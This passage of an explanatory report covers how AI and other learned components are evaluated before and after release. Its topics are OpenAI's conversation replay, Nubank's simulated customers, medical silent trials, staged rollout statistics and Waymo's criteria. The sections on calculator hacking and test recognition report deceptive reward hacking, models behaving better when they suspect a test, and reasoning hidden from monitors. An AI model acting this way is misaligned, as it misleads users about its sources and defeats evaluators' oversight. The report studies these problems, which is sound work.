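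The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but only the first set came before the release. The team filed that set on 6 March 2026 and replaced it on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. The March forecasts had no clear advantage over the hard prompts, since chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 13% of the time. For the April forecasts the figure was 0.6%, but it rose to 5% when the team corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

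### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search, so a user might believe the answer came from the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

Replay had both its best and its worst result on this fault. When Williams and colleagues audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the fault, which nobody had been tracking at the time. An audit before the real release would have exposed it. But for GPT-5.4, replay predicted that the fault's rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, and it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

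To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran a further replay after the release. Let r(X→Y) be the rate when model X answers conversations from model Y's deployment, and r(X) the real rate for X. Then

r(X→Y) / r(X) = [r(X→Y) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X)]

The ratio r(X→Y)/r(X→X) compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in what people ask. The ratio r(X→X)/r(X) compares simulated and real replies to conversations from the same deployment, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. These errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, as when one doubles it and the other halves it.

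For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves customers, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask. However, the researchers measured the effect of changed conversations only between fairly similar models, and that effect could be much larger when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't.

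### When a model recognises the test

Many language models can distinguish tests from real use, and some behave differently when they do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of replies when it classifies a conversation as real use and in 0.1% when it classifies it as a test. If it recognises 99% of test cases, the test will show a rate of 0.11%. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 0.96%, nearly nine times as high. This is covariate shift caused by the testers, and running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in use.

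Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it does what its developers intend) and for any thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

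| Measure | Ordinary tests | Replay | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model judges the record to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.84–76% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.12% |

Ordinary tests were easy to spot because of their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The 5.4% for real use comes largely from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

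Replay is much closer to real use than ordinary tests are. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

Newer models may also be more likely to consider whether they are being tested. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports December findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This can't be compared directly with the 5.1% for replay, because AISI counted how often the model considered the possibility, not how often a classifier labelled a record as a test. Judging how far the test was from real use would also require knowing how often the same model considers this in ordinary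 conversations.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that was easy to cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative and come from one task.

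In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its results in opposite directions. A model that misjudges what the testers want may therefore fail a test of something it does properly in real use.

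In its own audit, Anthropic connected a model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct the audit's results for this effect without knowing its direction and size.

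### Tools whose state changes

Replay is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Restoring all of them is often impossible. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model supply the tools' answers. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could look at the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their answers, and read-only versions of network services.

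To check realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same job and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own jobs in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, though, so they may share blind spots that a person or a different model wouldn't have. The simulator's answers can also look realistic but be wrong. If it reports that a file was saved when the real disk would have been full, the test misses how the agent would have handled the full disk. Access to the original run also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, which is when a forecast matters most.

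### Nubank's simulated customers

Replaying one reply doesn't show how a customer would respond to it, so Nubank, a digital bank with about 140 million customers, also simulates the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank does this for the chat agents that handle questions about payment cards in Brazil. A program called Snowglobe generates customers with different problems and ways of writing. These simulated customers talk to the agent over several turns, while simulated tools respond to the agent's requests for information or action.

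The team states in advance what a change should improve and what result would be good enough. It then runs the current agent and the changed agent through simulated conversations, and the changed agent is eligible for a live test only if it meets the criterion. Simulating a hundred conversations takes less than ten minutes.

The screen caught failed tool calls and a server setup that lacked the software to read the model's tool calls. It also exposed changes that made the agent worse. In simulation, the first version of the Card Management agent transferred customers to staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of conversations. Two versions with manually revised instructions did so in 34.0%, and a later version revised with the help of simulated examples did so in 16.0%.

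That last version then did much better in live use than the older Card Delivery agent. The share of sessions in which customers didn't ask for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher, and the net promoter score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) was almost 37 points higher. These results support the decision to release it but don't directly check the simulator, because the live test compared that version with the old agent, while the simulation compared it with earlier versions of the new one.

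Nubank also screened 29 configurations of the agent, using several openly available models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose, Qwen3.5, failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of its simulated conversations, against 2.4% for the model already in use. The team rewrote the model's instructions to reduce this weakness before the live test. In that test, the share of sessions without a request for a person rose by another 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. Nubank tested only candidates that passed the screen on live traffic, so the results can't show how many good candidates the screen rejected.

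The best direct check of the simulator uses four versions of the Card Delivery agent that had already been in service. The team scored 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each version with the same automated graders. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce one at least that high about 13% of the time. A simpler simulator, which prompted a language model to play the customer, ranked the best version last.

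Simulated customers also wrote too much. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 22% of simulated ones. An agent that copes with long explanations may still struggle with a customer who types only "card??". Staff who knew the agent well correctly identified 84% of real conversations and 70% of simulated ones from the text alone.

The screen simulated the tools that change anything, so it did not test the bank's own systems, how quickly they respond, or whether changes persist. If the real system accepted a new address but sent the card to the old one, every simulated conversation could still end well.

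### How simulators for driverless cars are checked

Developers of driverless cars also test new software by replaying recorded scenes. As with a conversation, the recording becomes unreliable once the software does something different from what happened. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind it may drive through it. Developers therefore often replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, much as Nubank did with its customers, and then have to show that these behave like real drivers.

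Developers of self-driving cars can check a simulator more directly than OpenAI can, by repeating the same manoeuvre on a test track and comparing the two runs. If the real car travels up to 1.5 metres further before stopping than the simulated one, a simulated stop 1 metre short of a pedestrian is not a pass, but a stop 5 metres short probably is. Developers can check the simulated sensors separately by comparing what the software detects in real and artificial images of the same scene. These comparisons support the simulator only for conditions similar to those tested, so a good match on dry asphalt is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for ice.

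OpenAI compares rates over many thousands of conversations. The comparison can confirm that a failure is about as common as predicted, but not that individual simulated conversations are realistic. A release decision usually depends on the rate, but a developer who wants to repair the fault also needs realistic individual cases.

### Rare failures and changing users

Replay can't find a failure that never occurs in the sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a million replays, but a service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce it about a hundred times a day. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Researchers could replay more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely and then reweight the results to match real proportions, but they would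 need to know which conversations those are. Hard prompts and deliberate attempts to provoke failures remain necessary.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive to rare cases. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. This assumes that the audit notices every kind that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected one fairly common fault, calculator hacking.

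Replay can also miss failures that develop slowly, because it usually covers only one reply. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long jobs after a series of incidents, then built tests from the failures it had observed. It reasoned that tests should match real jobs in length as well as in kind.

Graders for dishonesty also rely on reading the model's reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this checking possible are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had previously tested. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also leave a dishonest intention out of its reasoning.

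Changes in how people use a model are the hardest to anticipate. If a new model can book travel and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few requests for bookings, and no weighting can make up for cases that are missing. People also learn what a model is good at and change what they ask. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues now think that the most recent conversations would have been a better sample than the longer periods they used.

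They also tested forecasts based on much older conversations, using WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. That is a fairly small loss for conversations two or three years old, and it means outside researchers can roughly check OpenAI's forecasts without access to its records. But WildChat and the real traffic both consist of ordinary chat, so the result doesn't show how well old conversations would predict the behaviour of agents that use tools.

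## Releasing in stages and deciding whether the evidence is enough

Even a good forecast from replayed conversations or simulated customers needs checking in real use. Developers often do this in stages, so that a failure can do only limited harm while they are still learning how the component behaves. The stages usually follow the order below, though teams sometimes merge or skip them.

| Stage | New evidence | What it still hides | Reasons to stop or go back |
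|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode (a silent trial): nobody acts on the outputs | Accuracy on current inputs; missing data and late results | How people react to the outputs | Accuracy below a limit set in advance; too many cases without a usable result |
| Supervised use: a person approves or can override each action | Whether people use the outputs well | Failures that the supervisor corrects without recording them | A serious failure, even one the supervisor caught; supervisors who approve everything unread |
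| Limited release: the component acts alone at a few sites | Consequences of unsupervised action | Rare failures; other sites, seasons and users | Serious harm; more failures than earlier evidence allowed for |
| Wider release | Rare failures and unusual users | What would have happened without the component | A rising error rate; a new kind of failure |

A team can go back a stage only if the old version or a manual procedure still works. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* therefore calls for a tested fallback before any pilot, along with explicit human approval and limited privileges.

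### Shadow mode

Testing on old records can make a model look more usable than it is. A model that relies on the diagnosis code in a patient's file may do well on past patients but lack that code on the day of admission, because staff enter it at discharge. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs silent trials in pathology departments, and lists this among the problems such trials can expose, along with differences between the research and production data pipelines, eligible cases that the system never finds, and results that arrive too late to use.

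EAGLE performed much as its developers had hoped in a silent trial. It predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. Full gene sequencing takes two to three weeks, so hospitals also run a rapid test, which uses up some of a very small tissue sample. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) wanted to skip the rapid test whenever EAGLE's score was very high or very low. They set the cut-off scores using earlier samples, then ran the model on new samples as these arrived at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.896 on the earlier samples from primary tumours. With the least cautious cut-offs, the hospital could have skipped up to 43% of rapid tests and screened about as accurately as before.

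Other models have done worse in silent trials than in earlier tests. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of language-model agents that search doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 expert-labelled notes, the system had an F1 score of 0.92 for current side effects. From May to July 2025, it ran silently on 884 new notes and scored 0.72. The two scores combine the results in somewhat different ways, so the drop may not be exactly 20 points, but Gallifant and colleagues expected a fall because the patients and the way doctors wrote their notes had changed.

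*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at the University Hospital of Zurich on 38,141 MRI appointments from 2015 to 2021 to predict which patients wouldn't turn up. In a 13-month silent trial with 5,882 appointments, its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Drift explains part of the fall. The model's most useful predictor was the entry "None Given" as the reason for the appointment, which appeared on 13 to 15% of appointments from 2015 to 2019 but only 5 to 6% by 2023. Prostate scans meanwhile rose from 2 or 3% of appointments to nearly 10%.

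*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that how long a silent trial should last depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear. If 2% of patients have the outcome and the testers want 100 cases, they need about 5,000 patients. At 250 patients a week, that takes 20 weeks, plus the wait for the last outcomes. Practice varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Most of the trials reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the clinical facts on site.

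Shadow mode is less informative for a component that acts. If driving software would drift towards the kerb, the human driver still keeps the car straight, so the software never has to recover from its own mistake.

### When people start to use the outputs

After its silent trial, the Zurich hospital ran a nine-month test of whether the predictions were useful. A scheduling coordinator telephoned 274 high-risk patients to remind them of their appointments, while 460 other high-risk patients got no call. The patients who were due a call missed 21.9% of their appointments and the others missed 22.0%. There is no sign that calling helped, but with groups of this size, it could have reduced or increased missed appointments by about 6 percentage points.

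Patients who answered the phone missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't answer, but people who answer the phone may be better at keeping appointments anyway. If the calls had helped them much, the called group as a whole should have done better than the group that wasn't called. The list of patients was also less useful than expected. In the original test data, the 20 patients with the highest scores each week had missed 31% of their appointments. The hospital selected about 19 a week for the phone trial, and those it didn't call missed only 22%.

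Gallifant and colleagues got better results when they gave their system to people. Seventeen research staff labelled side effects in 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. The system reduced the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242 and raised the odds of labelling a note completely correctly by 45%. Agreement between staff rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85, where 1 is perfect. However, their accuracy in grading severity did not improve significantly, so some of the extra agreement may come from people accepting the same suggestions, including the wrong ones. If a hospital used agreement between reviewers as its safety check, the check would be much weaker once they all had the same assistant.

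For language-model features that influence what users do, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria set beforehand. Without such criteria, a team that has just launched a feature usually finds it easy to explain away the first failure.

### How large the next stage can be

Suppose a component has handled 10,000 supervised demands without a failure, where a failure includes anything the supervisor had to correct. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If conditions stay the same, 1,000 further demands carry at most about 0.3 expected failures:

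1,000 × 3/10,000 = 0.3

An operator who accepts 0.3 expected failures can release the component for 1,000 demands. If none fails, the bound becomes 3/11,000 and the next stage can have 1,100 demands with the same expected number of failures. Each stage is then 10% larger than the one before, so stage size doubles about every seven stages. An operator willing to accept 3 expected failures could make each stage as large as all the earlier experience combined.

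Staying the same is a hard condition to meet because removing the supervisor is already a change. New kinds of demand, such as the apple sorter's new variety, would make the bound even less reliable.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this gradual build-up "confidence bootstrapping". They use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the chance that the next stage passes without any mishap. The assessor states only P, the prior probability that the component has no fault that could cause a mishap. Let T be the number of past demands without a mishap, kT the size of the next stage, and q the failure rate if there is a fault. The chance of getting through the next stage is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

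[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + kT)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

For 10,000 past demands and 1,000 new ones, k is 0.1. An assessor who starts with P at 50% gets at least a 97.4% chance of no failure in the new demands, and one who starts at 10% gets about 90%. If the failure rate were at the 3-in-10,000 limit, the chance would be 74%. The Bayesian figures are higher because they allow for the possibility that the component has no fault.

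Larger steps require more prior confidence. The table gives the P needed for 95% confidence that the next stage will have no mishap. The last column converts the stage's size to calendar time for a fleet growing at a constant rate.

| Next stage ÷ past operation | Prior confidence needed | Time covered ÷ time so far, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
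| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

Bootstrapping works only if the steps are modest. In the last row, an operator who wants 95% confidence has to start with almost 95%, so past operation adds practically nothing.

Fleet growth uses up the allowance quickly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support 600 more if k is 5, enough for the same five vehicles to run for ten years. If a factory begins to add ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, they last more than 15 months.

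A single mishap proves that the component has a fault, so P falls to zero and the calculation gives no assurance. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, it is probably much worse than intended. Later, even an acceptable fleet will have accidents, so the method is no longer suitable.

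The larger difficulty for learned components is P, because hardly anyone can justify a substantial belief that a neural network never fails. Bishop and colleagues suggest that this belief may be plausible for a simple safety monitor in a factory or mine. For cars on public roads, they assume a very low failure rate instead of zero, which is a good approximation only over short periods.

### Monitoring after release

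Inputs are available immediately, so operators can monitor them from the first day. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested whether free monitoring tools detected a switch to another. The switch reduced one classifier's accuracy from 98% to 84%. Tools that compared batches of 16, 32 or 64 new pictures with the old ones generally detected the switch more often as the batches grew, but a drone has to take a whole batch of pictures before it can get an alarm. Tools that checked each picture separately were much faster, but when set to flag 95% of the new pictures, they also flagged 83 to 88% of the old ones.

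Input alarms don't show whether accuracy has changed, and input monitoring can't detect a pure concept shift, so operators also have to monitor outcomes and decide how many errors should raise an alarm. For example, if a component normally gets 2% of cases wrong and staff check 200 random cases a week, they expect to find four errors. An alarm set at nine errors a week will give about one false alarm a year and take two and a half weeks on average to detect a doubling of the error rate. An alarm set at seven will detect the doubling in about a week and a half on average, but give five or six false alarms a year. Seven is better if an alarm means an hour of extra checking, but if it means closing a service, the operator may prefer nine or may check more cases.

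These times assume that staff know the right answer within the week. A hospital that predicts which patients will die within six months has to wait six months for each label. In the meantime it can watch signs that appear sooner, such as how often staff override the model, although these may change for reasons other than the model's accuracy.

Acting on an output can also make it hard to tell whether the output was correct. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can use data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, but their conclusion depends on the simulation. A hospital has the same problem when an alarm leads to early antibiotics and the patient stays well. Nobody acts on the outputs in a silent trial, so it is the best time to measure false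 alarms, and the results are worth keeping for comparison.

Little is known about how well organisations do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical models after deployment, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting and retirement of old models, but limited direct evidence of what hospitals do.

### Updates, new sites and new users

EAGLE's silent trial supports its use on samples from primary tumours at one hospital. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, ran the same model on samples from 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The overall AUC was 0.83, a modest drop that is partly due to including metastatic samples. But the AUC was only 0.68 for Asian patients and 0.66 for samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The estimate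 for Asian patients is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.78. It was still only 0.67 when the researchers matched the groups for how common the mutation was, so the high mutation rate among Asian patients doesn't seem to explain the lower AUC.

A component's readiness should therefore be reassessed for each new site or user group, even if the component is identical, though the evaluation need not start from scratch. A short silent trial at the new site, with separate results for groups that were rare at the old one, would have revealed a difference like this before any doctor relied on the model.

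Evidence from old conditions counts for less in new ones than people tend to hope. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts out 80% confident that a driverless car meets its target, and 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence that the car meets its target rises to 84.4%. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raise it only to 89.9%, and adding more would hardly help.

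Updates need the same treatment, and for language models they include more than retraining. A changed prompt, a new document collection or wider permissions can alter what an agent does, and *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists each of these as a reason to consider validating it again. The supplier may also replace the underlying model. An operator who can't prevent this should at least arrange to be notified, and keep a fixed set of test cases ready to run the same day.

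### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. It is more useful in practice than a folder of test results, mainly because the writer has to connect each result to a claim and critics have something definite to challenge. The two EAGLE studies contain enough to sketch one.

| Part | What it might contain for EAGLE |
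|---|---|
| Claim | Skipping a quarter of rapid tests does not make screening for EGFR mutations less accurate |
| Operating conditions | Primary lung tumours at Memorial Sloan Kettering, with the present scanners; sequencing still follows |
| Evidence | AUC of 0.896 on 374 earlier samples and 0.890 in the silent trial; on the earlier samples, 95.4% of negative results were right, the same as for the rapid test alone |
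| Known objections | Much lower AUC for Asian patients and pleural samples in Boston |
| Remaining uncertainty | Whether the Boston weaknesses exist in New York; whether doctors would use the results as intended |

Each objection in the table also needs an answer. The hospital could keep using the rapid test for pleural samples until it had checked the model on them. Doing the same for Asian patients would be harder, because Rakaee and colleagues inferred ancestry from genetic data, which wouldn't be available when the hospital decided whether to skip the test.

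The last row can matter more than all the others. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point out that any assessment made before operation may be wrong, and give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly. Strigini (2025) puts numbers on this. Suppose a safety case claims a mishap rate of one in ten million per mission, and there is a 10% chance that the argument is mistaken and the true rate is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then

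0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is ten thousand times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Making the claim ten times stronger would therefore change almost nothing. A second, independent argument for a more modest rate would help a great deal, as would a period of closely watched operation without surprises.

#### What standards and regulators ask for

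The main standards for driverless cars cover different parts of the argument.

| Standard | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian at dusk | Measures in design and testing to find and reduce such weaknesses, and further checks during operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | A safety argument for the AI component, which adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults |
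| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous product | A safety case for deployment, which the company updates with experience from operation |

A developer could reasonably use all three and make the argument for the AI component one branch of the UL 4600 safety case. None of them gives a universal failure rate below which a car is ready, so the developer still has to choose and defend the targets.

Medical rules are more specific about changes. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device with a learned component. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the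 plan. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application.

This arrangement is sensible for retraining on new data, because the manufacturer has to choose the test and the pass mark before it knows the result. It helps less with unplanned changes. If patients or scanners change while the device stays the same, there may be no modification to trigger the plan, and the problem has to be found through monitoring.

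### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to judge whether a driverless car is ready, and it published its own criteria partly to encourage agreement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve such criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
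| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and with what consequences |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from any that don't |
| Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver in conflicts that others cause |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
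| Rules of the road | Scenario scores, and violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks on time |
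| Field safety | Monitoring on the road, with power to suspend the service |

A specialist reports on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts. It also decides which operating conditions the software is released for, how quickly it is released across the fleet, the maximum mileage, and how to divide that mileage between cities. The mileage limit serves the same purpose as the limit of 1,000 demands in the earlier example.

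The list goes well beyond the crash average that Waymo usually quotes in public. If the company counts stopping for school buses among its priority rules, the seventh criterion would require the success rate per encounter, which outsiders have been missing. But Favarò and colleagues publish no targets because, they argue, industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, and the final judgement is qualitative, so a poor score on one need not block a release, although single events have blocked releases. The process's independent reviewers also work for Waymo. Outsiders can learn what Waymo looks at, but not how close any release came to failing.

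### Risk to people who did not agree to it

Every release on public roads is partly an experiment on people who never agreed to take part. The argument for allowing it is that some evidence can't be had any other way. Test driving can't establish a low death rate before release, simulators contain only what their makers put in, and test tracks don't have children running out from behind parked cars. Bishop and colleagues call incremental deployment the only sure way of building up evidence that such a system is safe enough. Delay can also harm people without their consent, because if driverless cars really do have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, keeping them off the road means more injuries.

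Critics can reply that this benefit was unknown when the first cars went out, when the risk was also least certain. Passengers choose to ride, and patients in drug trials normally sign a consent form, but pedestrians can't opt out of traffic. The company gets most of the reward if the cars succeed, while strangers suffer some of the harm if they fail. Limiting the expected number of failures to 0.3 doesn't settle who should bear that harm.

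Learner drivers are a precedent. The public tolerates them because everyone has to learn on real roads. But learners drive under supervision until they pass a test that someone else sets, and the law limits how much risk they may impose.

The case for public exposure is strongest for failures that nobody can anticipate. It is much weaker for faults the company already knows about, such as Waymo's errors around school buses, because supervised cars can collect evidence about those at less risk to others. For unanticipated failures, a regulator could set the acceptable risk on the public's behalf and require companies to publish their mileage caps and stopping rules. Waymo's own Safety Board currently sets the company's caps.
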